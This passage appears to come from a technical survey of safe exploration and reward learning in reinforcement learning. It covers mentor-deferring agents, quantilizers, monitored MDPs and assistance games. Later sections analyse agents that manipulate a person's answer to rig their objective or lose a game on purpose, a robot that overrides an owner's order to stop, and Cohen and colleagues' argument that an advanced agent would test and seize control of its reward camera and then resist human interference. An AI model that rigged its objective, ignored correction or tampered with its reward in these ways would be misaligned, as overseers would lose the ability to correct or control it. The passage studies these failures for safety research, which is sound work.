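Cohen and colleagues say that Mentee's exploration is safe but that the agent has no overall safety guarantee, because poor generalisation could lead it into a trap while it is exploiting. The claim about exploration also needs qualifying, because Mentee is Bayes-optimal when it acts alone and can still run a dangerous experiment whenever the expected reward justifies one.

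### Delegative reinforcement learning

Kosoy's delegative reinforcement learning, from the 2019 paper with the two swapped actions, is designed to outperform the mentor. The agent leaves some decisions to the mentor, which Kosoy calls an adviser. According to Cohen and colleagues, the agent takes an action in a state only if it has already seen the mentor take it there.

Leaving exploration to a mentor solves the problem of the swapped actions. The agent lets the mentor take the first step, then copies what the mentor did and never has to test the other action.

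In Plaut and colleagues' summary, the mentor must take only safe actions and have some chance of taking the optimal one. It doesn't have to perform well on average or know which of its actions is best. Suppose a mentor spends half its time vacuuming, for a reward of 0.9, and half standing idle, for a reward of 0.1. The mentor averages 0.5, and Cohen and Hutter's theorem guarantees only that the pessimistic agent will approach at least that average. Kosoy's agent can infer that both actions are safe and learn to vacuum all the time.

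Kosoy's guarantee bounds regret, so falling into a trap counts as a loss. The average regret goes to 0 as the discount factor γ approaches 1, that is, as the agent becomes more patient. The bound grows in proportion to the number of states, which are the situations the agent can distinguish.

These stronger results need stronger assumptions. The agent must observe the state fully, the number of states must be finite, and the agent must start with a finite list of hypotheses that includes the truth. Cohen and Hutter object that in a complex environment an agent rarely sees the same state twice. If the environment also changes over time, an action that was safe for the mentor last year may not be safe today.

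### Asking for help in unfamiliar states

An agent that never sees the same state twice can still compare each new state with earlier ones. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) uses this idea to study an agent whose only goal is to avoid irreparable errors. At every step, each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, and the agent tries to maximise the product of these probabilities over the actions it takes. Even small risks add up, since an agent that runs a 0.1% risk at each of 1,000 steps has only a 37% chance of surviving them all.

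If an agent asks its mentor for help on a share of steps that falls toward 0 as its lifetime grows, then in the worst case it is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor could avoid one with certainty. But if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn, both the share of steps on which the agent asks and its total extra risk of catastrophe compared with the mentor's can go to 0 as its lifetime grows.

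In their 2025 paper, Plaut and colleagues extend this to an agent that also has to earn reward. They describe each state by n numbers and make an assumption they call local generalisation. If the agent is in state s and does what the mentor would have done in an earlier state s′, the probabilities of what happens next differ from those under the mentor's action in s by at most L times the distance between s and s′, where L is a constant.

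The agent first predicts which action the mentor would take. It then looks for a past state, within a distance ε of the current one, in which it asked for help and the mentor took that action. If it finds one, it takes the predicted action. Otherwise it asks the mentor, does what the mentor does and remembers the answer. It also occasionally asks at random to improve its predictions. It never uses the rewards it receives, so everything it learns about how to act comes from the mentor.

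The agent sets ε according to T, the number of steps it expects to act for, and becomes more careful when T is larger. Its total risk of an irreparable error, beyond the mentor's own, then goes to 0 as T grows. An irreparable error costs at most T in reward, so an extra risk of p costs at most about p × T in total, or p per step. The average loss therefore goes to 0 too. Ignoring logarithms and constants, Plaut and colleagues prove that both the total regret and the number of questions are at most of the order of

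T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)).

Regret here is the difference between the agent's total reward and what the mentor would have earned from the same starting state. An agent that ruins itself when the mentor would have done well has very high regret, unlike in Cohen and Hutter's theorem. Plaut and colleagues know of no earlier guarantee of this kind for environments with traps and infinitely many states.

The agent can still ask an enormous number of questions. If the constants are ignored, an agent whose states are each described by one number would ask on 1% of steps once T reaches 10⁸. With ten numbers per state, T would have to reach 10⁴⁴ for the same rate. Plaut and colleagues suggest giving the agent earlier data at the start so that it doesn't have to cover every possible situation by asking. They also acknowledge that the agent needs to measure similarity perfectly, although reliably detecting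 unfamiliar inputs is an unsolved problem in machine learning.

### Staying close to a trusted policy

Another approach starts with a trusted policy, often an imitation of a person, and lets the agent improve on it while limiting how far the agent can depart from it. In 2016, Jessica Taylor proposed a simple version called a quantilizer. It ranks the available actions by expected reward, keeps the best ones that together make up a fraction q of the trusted policy's probability, and picks among them with the same relative probabilities as the trusted policy. If the trusted policy picks evenly among 100 cleaning plans and q = 0.1, the quantilizer picks evenly among the ten best.

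A quantilizer can't make any plan more than 1/q times as likely as it is under the trusted policy. If the trusted policy chooses a disastrous plan one time in 10,000, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 does so at most one time in 1,000. This limit holds even if the designers don't know which plans are disastrous. But the protection weakens quickly if the agent quantilizes at every step instead of choosing a whole plan once. With q = 0.5, a sequence of 20 actions can become about a million times as likely.

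Designers can also subtract a penalty from the reward for departing from the trusted policy. The usual measure is the KL divergence, the average of

log₂ [π(a) / π₀(a)]

over the actions a that the agent's policy π takes, where π₀ is the trusted policy. An agent that always takes an action to which π₀ gives a probability of 1/1,000 incurs a divergence of about 10 bits. If π₀ never takes the action, the divergence is infinite. Developers of language models commonly use such penalties when they train a model with reinforcement learning.

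*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024), a later paper by Cohen and others, criticises penalties on an agent's divergence from a learned imitation of a trusted policy, rather than from the policy itself. A Bayesian imitator averages over many hypotheses about the person it imitates, and the agent can exploit improbable ones. Suppose the imitator assigns 99% probability to the hypothesis that a person would never do something harmful, and 1% to the hypothesis that the person would do it at every step. An agent that does it at every step incurs a total divergence of log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits, however long it continues, because the first harmful action is evidence for the improbable hypothesis and the imitator then predicts more of the same. The divergence from the real person, who would never do it, would be infinite.

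The paper recommends an imitator that is pessimistic in much the same way as Cohen and Hutter's agent. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021) had already described one that asks for help. This imitator considers several plausible models of the person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. Suppose one model gives "left" and "right" probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and another gives them 0.4 and 0.6. The imitator goes left with probability 0.4, goes right with probability 0.3, and asks the person with the remaining probability of 0.3.

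With high probability, this imitator converges to the person's behaviour while asking only a limited amount. An event that would be extremely unlikely with the person in control also stays unlikely with the imitator, if the world responds to an action the same way whoever chose it. The precedent theorem does not guarantee this, as the coin example showed. But an imitator cannot use reward to improve on the person.

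Using the pessimistic imitator in the penalty allows some improvement. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* proves that if the imitator is cautious enough, the penalty is at least as strict as one based on the real person. It sums up the principle as "Don't do anything I might never do". But when the imitator is too unsure to give any action much probability, every policy may incur a large penalty, and the agent may continue to need human help.

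### What caution costs

Most of these designs are far from practical. Cohen and Hutter say their agent is tractable only with a very simple set of models, though they hope approximations will keep its good properties. Mentee ran on a grid because it could treat each cell separately. Plaut and colleagues avoid Bayesian calculations, but their algorithm also needs a lot of computation.

All of them also depend on how the mentor behaves in situations that the agent has helped to create. A simpler arrangement is to let the mentor watch and veto dangerous actions. Cohen and colleagues consider this better than Mentee if the mentor can recognise danger in time, but they doubt that a human always could. Some dangerous sequences of actions may be so complicated that a human would neither carry them out nor recognise them as dangerous. Deferring to the mentor helps in such cases because the mentor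 only has to act safely, not judge the agent's plans.

Caution also rules out good experiments. The precedent theorem applies to any event, so a pessimist is as reluctant to cause an unprecedented success as an unprecedented disaster. If the mentor never opens the cupboard, a sufficiently pessimistic household robot probably never will, even if there is an excellent mop inside. Kosoy's guarantee avoids this loss only under the assumption that the mentor sometimes takes the best action.

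Cohen and Hutter still expect a pessimist to outperform a human mentor in many tasks. They argue that people often overlook patterns that are 99% certain given what they have seen, and that an agent with β = 0.99 could exploit those patterns. This seems plausible when the agent can infer the pattern from observations it already has. But the agent can't learn the new action's reward this way in the three-model example, because neither taking the familiar action nor watching a mentor who always takes it provides any evidence about that reward.

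## Learning a reward the agent cannot see

Trying a new action teaches an agent nothing about the action's reward if that reward stays hidden. When the household robot's owner goes out, the owner still cares about the floor, but the robot receives no score. To find out which actions are good, the robot has to give something up to see its reward, go where rewards are visible, or infer from people's behaviour what they want.

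### Paying to look

*Active Reinforcement Learning* (Krueger, Evans and colleagues, 2020) studies an agent that chooses at every step both an action and whether to see the resulting reward. The agent tries to maximise its total reward, including rewards it doesn't see, minus a penalty c for each reward it chooses to see. In a clinical trial, for example, the reward is how the patient fares, and measuring it may take an expensive test.

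The noiseless arm from earlier has a 20% chance of being better than the known arm. With ten steps left, one trial raises the expected total reward by 0.48, so the agent should give up as much as 0.48 in reward to see the result. With 100 steps left, it should give up as much as 7.68.

In a bandit, the best strategy is to look at the reward for some number of steps at the start and then never again. If the agent doesn't look on one step, it has the same information on the next step and less time to use what it would learn, so it doesn't look then either.

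An agent loses much more reward telling two similar arms apart when it must give up some reward for each observation. If the arms' average rewards differ by Δ, telling them apart takes roughly 1/Δ² pulls. In an ordinary bandit, each pull of the worse arm loses only Δ, so the total loss is about 1/Δ. In an active bandit, where each observation subtracts c from the agent's reward, the total is about c/Δ². The agent can instead guess, which may lose Δ at each of n steps. The worst case is the gap at which the two losses are equal, where regret is on the order of √n in an ordinary bandit and n^(2/3) in an active one. Over a million steps, ignoring constants, that is 1,000 against 10,000.

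Thompson sampling can't determine when the agent should look at its reward, because in every environment it could sample, the optimal plan is to take the best action and avoid the penalty for looking. Optimism fails for the same reason. Considering only the value of the next look also fails, because one result rarely changes which arm seems best. If one arm has succeeded in eight of ten pulls and another in five of ten, no single result can reverse their order, so the next look seems worthless even though twenty more might be valuable.

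Krueger and colleagues estimate how many times in a row the agent would have to observe its reward for the second-best arm to catch up with the best. Their agent keeps observing as long as the total penalty for that many observations is below a chosen multiple of the loss it expects from committing to the best arm now. In simulations over 10,000 steps, with penalties of 2 and 50 per observation, this rule never quite beat the best competing method, but its performance held up better when the penalty changed.

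When actions also move the agent between states, some rewards aren't worth seeing at any price. Every game of chess begins from the same position, so knowing the reward for that position can't improve a player's choices. One of the paper's algorithms looks at each action in each state about

k × (episodes left) × (value of knowing its reward) / c

times, where k is a constant. With k = 1, 1,000 episodes left, a value of 0.02 per episode and a price of 2, that makes ten looks. This worked well in a corridor that forked only at the end, where the agent could ignore every state before the fork. In a plain corridor with a reward at the far end, it looked too often and did worse than simpler rules. Never looking did remarkably well there when looks were expensive. Krueger and colleagues describe these experiments as limited.

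*Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Schulze and Evans, 2018) relates the problem to Bayes-adaptive decision processes, in which the agent's beliefs are part of its state. The agent can then treat observing the reward like any other experiment.

### Rewards that are sometimes invisible

Often an agent must take other steps before it can see its reward. A robot may have to call its owner or carry a sensor into the room. *Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues, 2024) introduced a framework for such cases. It adds a monitor, which has its own states and determines whether the agent sees its reward. The agent's actions can change the monitor's state, sometimes for a penalty.

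The agent's goal includes the rewards it doesn't see. The theory also assumes a truthful monitor, which shows either the true reward or nothing. A robot that enters its own scores on the phone would break this assumption.

Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling (2024), in *Beyond Optimism*, give an example where optimism fails. An agent stands in a corridor between a small coin nearby and a large coin farther away. It sees what a coin is worth only if it has pressed a button, which carries a penalty. An optimistic agent expects both coins to be excellent, so it takes the nearer one without pressing the button. Because it sees no reward, it has no reason to lower its estimate, and it takes the same coin again.

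Their solution separates exploring from estimating reward. The agent counts how often it has taken each action in each state and targets the least-tried combination. If log t (where t is the current step) divided by the target's count exceeds a threshold, the agent heads for the target. Otherwise, it pursues reward. With a threshold of 0.5, it needs to have tried every combination about 14 times by step 1,000 but only about 28 times by step 1,000,000, so exploration takes up a shrinking share of its time. To learn how to reach each target, the agent gives itself a point, which it can always see, for arriving.

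The agent's behaviour provably converges to the optimal policy if every reward is visible under some condition, the monitor is truthful, and the agent can reach any state from any other, which rules out traps. Parisi and colleagues tested the method on small grids with five kinds of monitor, running each case 100 times. It was the only method that found the optimal policy in the vast majority of runs for every grid and monitor. Randomly hiding nonzero rewards half the time was enough to mislead the optimistic agent.

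Exploring cannot settle which policy is best if some reward is never visible. If the owner never checks the spare room, for example, the robot observes the same things whether cleaning it earns 1 or −1. For such cases, *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) aims for the policy that would be best if every unobservable reward had its lowest possible value. In its example, an agent can go to a snake, to some gold bars, or to a place whose reward it can never observe. The agent takes the gold, even if the third place holds a treasure chest. This resembles the caution of Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent and has the same drawback.

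Pessimism about every reward not yet seen would also stop the agent from looking for those it could see. The algorithm therefore has two kinds of episode. In most, it pursues reward, with a bonus for actions it has rarely tried, and assumes the worst about rewards it has never seen. In the others, it tries to make unseen rewards visible. After n failed attempts with an action, it treats the chance of seeing the reward as at most

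1 − e^(−β/n)

where β is a constant. For β = 3, this limit is 26% after ten failures and 3% after a hundred, so the agent gradually loses interest. In the experiments, the number of looking episodes grew only with the logarithm of the total.

Kazemipour and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the agent's policy is close to this cautious optimum at all but a limited number of steps. Their bound on that number is proportional to 1/ρ, where ρ is the smallest nonzero probability of seeing a reward. If the robot sees a reward one time in twenty, the bound is twenty times as high as it would be if the robot always saw the reward.

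On 48 test problems, the new algorithm beat the one from *Beyond Optimism* on 43 and matched it on the other five. In a separate test, the agent lost 10 points on some squares but never observed the loss. The older algorithm kept visiting those squares, while the new one learned to avoid them. But this test favoured pessimistic estimates, because the hidden rewards were the lowest possible. Kazemipour and colleagues note that the older algorithm would also converge if it started with pessimistic estimates.

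### Guessing from similar cases

These algorithms keep a separate record for every state, so they can't infer an unseen reward from the rewards of similar states. Mohammedalamen and Bowling used neural networks to make this inference in *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (2025; newer version in the *Reinforcement Learning Journal*, 2026). Their simulated robot waters plants on a 10 × 10 grid. It earns 1 for watering a dry plant, and loses 1 for watering a wet one and 0.2 for spilling water on the floor. One network learns to predict rewards from those the robot has seen, and a second uses the predictions to learn how to act.

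When asking to see its reward carried a penalty of 0.2, the robot soon learned to water the plants and stopped asking. A version that treated unseen rewards as zero asked at every step, because watering a plant without asking counted as earning nothing.

In another test, the robot could see rewards only in the left half of the room, but it watered plants about equally well in both halves. Formally, this problem is unsolvable, because everything the robot had seen was consistent with watering on the right being harmful. The robot succeeded because its network treated similar plants alike, which happened to be correct. When the researchers put cacti in the right half, where watering them carried an unseen 1-point penalty, the robot watered them about as often as the other plants.

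A more cautious version of the robot uses 500 reward networks trained from different random starting points. Their predictions tend to differ where the robot has seen few relevant rewards. The cautious robot repeatedly draws ten of the networks and improves its policy for the one that predicts the lowest reward. In this test, it could learn about cacti in the left half, and the right half also contained unfamiliar kinds of plant. The ordinary robot watered one unfamiliar kind about 4.0 times per episode, more than it watered the familiar plants on the left, though this varied greatly between runs (the 95% interval was 0.8 to 8.0). The cautious robot watered that kind about a fifth as often as the ordinary robot did, and watered the familiar plants slightly more often. It would have avoided the unfamiliar plant just as much if the plant had needed water.

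### Learning from a person who knows the objective

In an assistance game, a person and an agent share one objective, but only the person knows what it is. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues formalised the idea in 2016 as cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. The agent receives no score. It starts with a prior over possible objectives and treats the person's actions as evidence about which one is correct.

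Suppose the robot finds a pile of old newspapers. Throwing them out is worth 1 if the owner wants them gone and −1 if not, and leaving them is worth 0. If the robot assigns probability p to the owner wanting them gone, throwing them out without asking is worth p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1. If the owner always answers correctly, asking first is worth p, because the robot then throws them out only when the owner wants that. Compared with the better of the two options without asking, asking therefore adds p or 1 − p, whichever is smaller.

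At p = 0.5, the answer is worth 0.5, so the robot should ask even if interrupting the owner subtracts 0.2. But if the owner is about to tidy up anyway, the robot may do better to wait. Say an owner who wants the papers gone has a 90% chance of putting one in the recycling, and an owner who wants to keep them has a 10% chance. Asking now is worth 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. Watching first is worth 0.4, since half the time the robot sees a paper go into the recycling, raises p to 0.9 and acts with an expected value of 0.8. Waiting is therefore better than asking if the delay subtracts less than 0.1.

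After seeing that, the robot would gain only 0.1 from asking, which is too little to justify interrupting. After a second such observation, p is about 0.988 and the gain falls to 0.012. The robot asked because it was uncertain, so the evidence that makes it more useful also removes its reason to ask.

Its reason to accept correction fades in the same way. Suppose the robot announces its plan and the owner can stop it, but the owner makes the wrong decision with probability e. Letting the owner decide is worth

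p × (1 − e) − (1 − p) × e = p − e

which is better than acting regardless only if p is below 1 − e. With e = 0.1 and p = 0.6, deferring is worth 0.5 and acting regardless 0.2. If the owner says stop, p falls to 14% and the robot obeys. At p = 0.95, deferring is worth 0.85 and acting regardless 0.9. Even after an order to stop, this robot would still be 68% sure that the owner wants the papers gone, so it would throw them out.

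Overruling the owner is reasonable if the robot's 95% confidence is well founded, but if that confidence comes from a bad model of the owner, the robot ignores correction when it needs it. This can happen when the robot's prior gives no probability to the owner's real objective, in which case no amount of evidence would teach the robot that objective.

### When the agent can choose the answer

The newspaper example treats the owner's wishes as a fact that the robot can discover but not change. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) analyses agents for which this may not hold. These agents pursue an objective while still learning what it is. A learning process is a rule that assigns probabilities to the possible reward functions after every complete history. If the rule is "pursue whatever the owner says", the agent can benefit from influencing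 what the owner says.

Suppose objectives A and B are equally likely. The agent gets a reward of 1.0 if it pursues A and A is correct, 0.4 if it pursues B and B is correct, and nothing if it pursues the wrong one. If it asks the owner an honest question first, its expected reward is 0.5 × 1.0 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7. But by giving up 0.1 of reward, it can make sure the answer is "A", perhaps by asking a leading question while the owner is half asleep. If the answer determines the objective, the agent's reward is 1.0 − 0.1 = 0.9. It has learned nothing, because the owner would have said "A" whichever objective was correct.

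| Plan | Score if the answer determines the objective | Expected reward if the objective is a fixed fact |
|---|---|---|
| Ask honestly | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Force the answer "A" | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Pursue A without asking | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The first column assumes that the agent keeps both objectives at 50% until it gets an answer. An agent that uses this measure may even refuse a free and honest answer. Suppose it can already tell that the owner would say "B". If it asks, it can score at most 0.4, but if it pursues A without asking, it scores 0.5.

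Good's theorem doesn't apply here because it evaluates every act by one fixed utility function. It also assumes that the agent's current belief equals the average of the beliefs it may have after the observation. The honest question meets this condition, since the probability of A is equally likely to become 1 or 0, which averages to 0.5. The forced answer violates it by always raising the probability from 0.5 to 1.

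The guarantee holds again if the objective is a fact that the agent's actions can't change and the agent accounts for how it obtained the answer. A forced "A" is equally likely under both objectives, so it leaves the probability at 0.5. Forcing it is then worth 0.4, less than not asking. Good's other conditions still apply.

### Riggable and influenceable learning

Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process uninfluenceable if it amounts to discovering facts about the environment. Formally, there must be fixed probabilities P(R | μ) for each reward function R in each environment μ such that, after every complete history h,

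P(R | h) = Σ_μ P(R | μ) × P(μ | h)

The agent's actions can then affect what it finds out about the environment but not which objective is correct in it.

A weaker requirement is that the process be unriggable, which means that the agent can't change the reward function it expects to end up with. From any point on, the average

Σ_h P(h | π) × (average reward function after h)

must be the same for every policy π. A process that fails this test is riggable. In the example above, an honest question gives an average of ½A + ½B and the forced answer gives A, so the process is riggable.

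Armstrong and colleagues illustrate the definitions with a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts the answer as its objective:

- If the parents always agree, the process is uninfluenceable, because asking either one reveals the same fact.
- If the child knows that its mother would say "banker" and its father "doctor", the process is riggable, because the child chooses its objective by choosing whom to ask.
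- If the answers are independent and equally likely, the process is unriggable but influenceable. Either parent gives each answer half the time. But when the parents disagree, the objective still depends on which one the child asks, so no fact about the world settles it.

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but an unriggable one can still allow manipulation. In another of their examples, a coin toss determines whether an agent plays chess as white or black. Before the toss, the agent can arrange to be rewarded for its opponent's victory instead of its own. The average reward function is half "white wins" and half "black wins" either way, so the process is unriggable. But losing is much easier than winning, so the agent makes the switch and loses on purpose.

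The paper also proves a partial converse, that any unriggable process has the same average reward function after every complete history as some uninfluenceable process over a possibly larger set of environments. This result doesn't remove the chess player's incentive, because the two processes lead to the same optimal behaviour. The objectives in the matching uninfluenceable process can also be strange. For the child with independent parents, one version gives the world where both parents say "banker" an objective of 1.5 times the banker's reward minus half the doctor's.

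Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent with an unriggable learning process never chooses a policy that is certain to do worse than another on every objective it might learn. An agent with a riggable process may. Suppose an agent learns its objective by asking a parent. The mother would say "banker", which earns 10, and the father would say "doctor", which earns 1. Asking the mother lowers the score by 1 under either objective, but the agent still asks her because it then scores 9 instead of 1. Any riggable process leads to this kind of sacrifice under some relabelling of its reward functions.

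They tested these ideas on a small grid where the agent could walk to either parent, to some money worth 10 to a banker, or to a stethoscope worth 1 to a doctor. Each step reduced the reward by 0.1. They took the mother's answer as the correct objective and compared the standard agent with a "counterfactual" one, whose objective was whatever the mother would have said if the agent had gone straight to her.

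| What the agent knows about the parents | Standard agent's behaviour | Its score by its own measure | Its reward under the correct objective | Counterfactual agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother says "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both say "doctor" | Avoids both and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Answers are independent | Asks the father, who is nearer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
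| Parents always agree | Asks the father | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first case, the standard agent asks a question whose answer it already knows, because "banker" becomes its objective only once it hears the answer. In the second, it avoids asking because it knows the answer would lower its expected reward.

The counterfactual method can make any learning process uninfluenceable. Suppose an agent is told to maximise whatever reward function someone puts in an envelope within the next hour. It could write its own function and put that in the envelope. It gains nothing by doing this if it must instead maximise the function that would have been there had the agent never been switched on. But the agent then has to work out what would have happened, and its designers have to define terms such as "asking a parent" precisely. Armstrong and colleagues expect that almost any process people can modify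 while the agent is running will be riggable, so the designers also have to settle much of this in advance.

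## The argument that advanced agents will investigate the source of their reward

An agent that sees every reward can still be wrong about what the reward measures. In 2022, Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne argued in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that a sufficiently advanced agent would experiment to find out, and would then take control of whatever delivers its reward, with catastrophic results for people. The argument is informal, and several of its six assumptions are only claims about what is likely.

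### The box and the camera

In *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, a Hear This Idea interview about the paper, Cohen describes a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1. The number always accurately measures how good the world is as a fraction of how good it could be. The designers point a camera at the box, and software reads the digits and passes them to the agent as its reward. Nobody can write down a full model of the real world, so the agent has to learn for itself how its actions affect the number.

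The distal hypothesis is that the reward equals the number on the box, while the proximal hypothesis is that it equals the number the camera records. There are other hypotheses, such as that the reward equals the number that travels down the wire from the software. As long as nothing has come between the box and the camera, the distal and proximal hypotheses predict every past reward equally well, so their relative probability stays at its prior value no matter how much the agent observes.

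The agent can test the distal and proximal hypotheses by holding a sheet of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera while the box shows 0.6. The distal hypothesis predicts a reward of 0.6, and the proximal one predicts 1. The camera determines the reward, so the agent receives 1, and this one test refutes the distal hypothesis. From then on, the agent's best plan is to keep a 1 in front of the camera and stop anyone from taking it away.

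If the agent had stayed convinced of the distal hypothesis, it would have tried to make the world better. The box is right by definition, but its number has to reach the agent through physical equipment. The problem comes from that step, not from designers rewarding the wrong thing. Cohen therefore dislikes the term "specification gaming", which suggests that more careful designers could avoid the problem. He sees the same ambiguity in agents that infer a goal from people's behaviour. Such an agent might conclude that people act to improve the world, or that they act to get human-like actions recorded on its machine.

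In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) distinguish tampering with the information that goes into a reward function, as with the sheet of paper, from tampering with the function itself. They call tampering an instrumental goal if the agent can tamper and doing so would raise the reward it observes. They use causal diagrams to show when a design removes this incentive, though a diagram can't prove that an incentive is present. Their analysis concerns what would raise the agent's reward, which leaves open whether an agent that doesn't yet know this would give up any reward to find out. The six assumptions are meant to answer that question.

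### The six assumptions

| Assumption | What it contributes | Where it may fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The agent generates hypotheses about its environment at least as well as a human | The agent thinks of the proximal hypothesis | Narrow agents that never need to work out a new task |
| 2. The agent understands the costs and benefits of learning and acts rationally on them | It runs the test if the test is worthwhile | Pessimistic agents |
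| 3. The agent has no large prior bias against the proximal hypothesis | The hypothesis is probable enough to be worth testing | Agents that have only ever seen a chess board |
| 4. A test is possible, and cheap under both hypotheses | The benefit exceeds the cost | Agents with short horizons, or that no longer see their reward |
| 5. If no theoretical argument could rule an achievement out, an agent with a rich enough choice of actions can probably manage it | Some plan gives lasting control of the reward | Agents in a sealed room |
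| 6. A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a less capable one at any game that can be won | People cannot stop the plan | Agents not much more capable than people |

Assumptions 1 to 4 lead to the experiment, and the other two lead from its result to the loss of human control.

In support of Assumption 1, Cohen gives the example of an agent that talks to a depressed patient. The agent could hardly outperform a human therapist unless it was at least as good at guessing what caused the depression and what might relieve it. Guessing where reward comes from takes the same ability.

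Assumption 3 depends heavily on the agent's task. An agent that has only ever played chess can explain its rewards by supposing that the world is a chess board and that winning produces reward. The proximal hypothesis would have to add the Earth, a computer that simulates the game and a memory cell that records the result, so Cohen expects such an agent to dismiss it. But an agent that does useful work in the world has to model computers and cameras anyway, so the proximal hypothesis adds little complexity. He also expects developers to give many agents ready-made models of the world, much as they now build on pre-trained networks.

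One of Cohen's interviewers suggested teaching the agent the difference by holding up sheets of paper during training. Cohen replied that the designers would need some way to mark those rewards as invalid, such as a button. A slightly longer version of the proximal hypothesis would then still fit the data: reward equals the number the camera sees unless someone has pressed the button. Enough such complications might eventually make the hypothesis too complex for the agent to consider, and he would like researchers to investigate this.

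Assumptions 5 and 6 explain why the agent would not settle for a sheet of paper. People would remove the paper or switch the agent off, so the agent needs lasting control over anyone who might interfere. Even if it expected to keep maximal reward for a million years with probability 1 − 10⁻⁶, it would still act to raise that probability to 1 − 10⁻⁷, for example by building a defence against comets. It would compete with people for energy they need for things such as growing food. Cohen doubts that other AI systems could guard against this, because a more advanced agent could offer to secure maximal reward for the guards too. This argument assumes that the guards also satisfy the first four assumptions, and a guard with a short horizon might gain little from the offer.

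### When the test is worth its cost

Let p be the agent's probability for the proximal hypothesis, g the extra reward per step that it could get by controlling what the camera sees, N the number of steps left after the test, and c the reward that the test gives up. If the distal hypothesis is true, the agent loses c and carries on as before. If the proximal one is true, it also gains g at each of the N steps. Testing is worthwhile when

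p × g × N > c

Suppose the agent currently earns 0.9 per step, so that g is at most 0.1. With p = 0.01 and N = 10,000, the left side is 0.01 × 0.1 × 10,000 = 10. The agent would go without reward for eleven steps to run a test that it is 99% sure will teach it nothing useful. The same calculation justified trying an unknown arm in a bandit problem, though the source of uncertainty was different.

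At p = 0.01, the agent has no reason to tamper without testing first. Suppose that controlling the camera full-time made the agent neglect the world, and the number on the box fell to 0.5. If the distal hypothesis were true, the agent would then lose 0.4 per step. Tampering without a test has the higher expected reward only if 0.1 × p exceeds 0.4 × (1 − p), which means p must be above 0.8.

The result is sensitive to several things that the basic inequality leaves out. In the table, the test gives up 1 point of reward.

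| Change to the example | Expected gain | Expected loss | Worth testing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 1 | Yes |
| Only 100 steps left | 0.1 | 1 | No |
| Only a 5% chance of being able to exploit the result | 0.5 | 1 | No |
| A 0.2% chance that the operators respond by shutting the agent down | about 10 | 19 | No |
| The agent plans for the worst plausible case | 0 | 1 | No |

The prior matters as much as the horizon. AIXI's prior halves a hypothesis's weight for each extra bit in its description. If the two hypotheses differ only in length and the proximal one is ten bits longer, its probability is about 1 in 1,025, and the test is not quite worthwhile over 10,000 steps. If it is twenty bits longer, the agent would need more than ten million steps to make the test worthwhile. Assumption 3 therefore has to exclude even fairly modest differences in complexity, unless the test requires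 very little sacrifice or the agent's future is very long.

A shutdown works like a trap. If the test has a probability q of leading to zero reward forever, and the agent now earns v per step, the condition becomes approximately

p × g × N > c + q × v × N

With v = 0.9 and the other numbers unchanged, the test stops being worthwhile once q reaches about 0.001. As with other traps, a longer future barely raises this limit, which is only about 0.0011 over a million steps.

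Cohen accepts that operators would shut down an agent they caught tampering. But he thinks anyone who claims that a test must be difficult or risky has to argue, in each case, that an extremely capable agent could find no easy and safe test among everything it might do. This is persuasive about effort, since holding up a sheet of paper takes almost none, but less so about the risk of discovery. A test has to make the camera's number differ from the box's to separate the hypotheses, so anyone who compares the two records can detect it. The agent would have to be very confident that nobody was comparing them or that nobody would mind.

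The agent might also learn what determines its reward without running an experiment. If a smudge on the lens once made a 3 look like an 8 and the agent could tell that this had happened, its reward at that moment would support the proximal hypothesis. The agent would get this evidence without doing anything suspicious, so safeguards that only discourage experiments would not stop it from learning this way.

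The third row of the table links the experiment to the assumptions about taking control. Good's theorem implies that information has no value to an agent if it cannot change the agent's choices. If people would almost certainly remove the paper, an agent gains little from knowing that it works, so a weak agent has less reason to investigate than a powerful one. Cohen told Hear This Idea that he doubts the argument applies to agents that are only somewhat advanced. Tampering would be a poor choice for an agent that operators could still switch off.

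A short horizon is the most direct way to make Assumption 4 fail. A discount factor of γ = 0.99 is equivalent to about 100 undiscounted steps here, and the test only breaks even at γ = 0.999. Cohen's extreme example is an agent that cares only about its next five rewards and considers one hypothesis a billion times as likely as the other. But he warns that an agent that maximises reward until a timer runs out could benefit from stopping the timer, so designers should consider how long that would take, as well as how long it would take to seize power.

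The assumption also fails if the agent stops seeing its reward and knows this. It can then never test the hypotheses, because they no longer predict different observations. Cohen expects such an agent to maximise the weighted average of the rewards under the two hypotheses. A capable enough agent would put a 1 in front of the camera and devote vast resources both to protecting it and to raising the number on the box. Blocking the experiment would therefore not stop the tampering, but the agent would still have a reason to improve the world. He places a design by Tom Everitt in the same group. That agent judges every plan by the rewards it would have seen under a fixed safe policy. Since a safe policy would never cover the camera, the agent never learns which hypothesis is true.

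### How likely the agent is to weigh learning rationally

Cohen argues for Assumption 2 by saying that an agent can hardly be extremely competent if it chooses badly what to learn about. Designers might build in the ability to choose well, or a training process might find it by searching through many policies. He told the podcast Hear This Idea that he lists this as an assumption because he has designed an agent that violates it, a pessimistic agent that defers to a mentor. This agent declines the camera test because, in the worst case it considers plausible, it would lose c and gain nothing.

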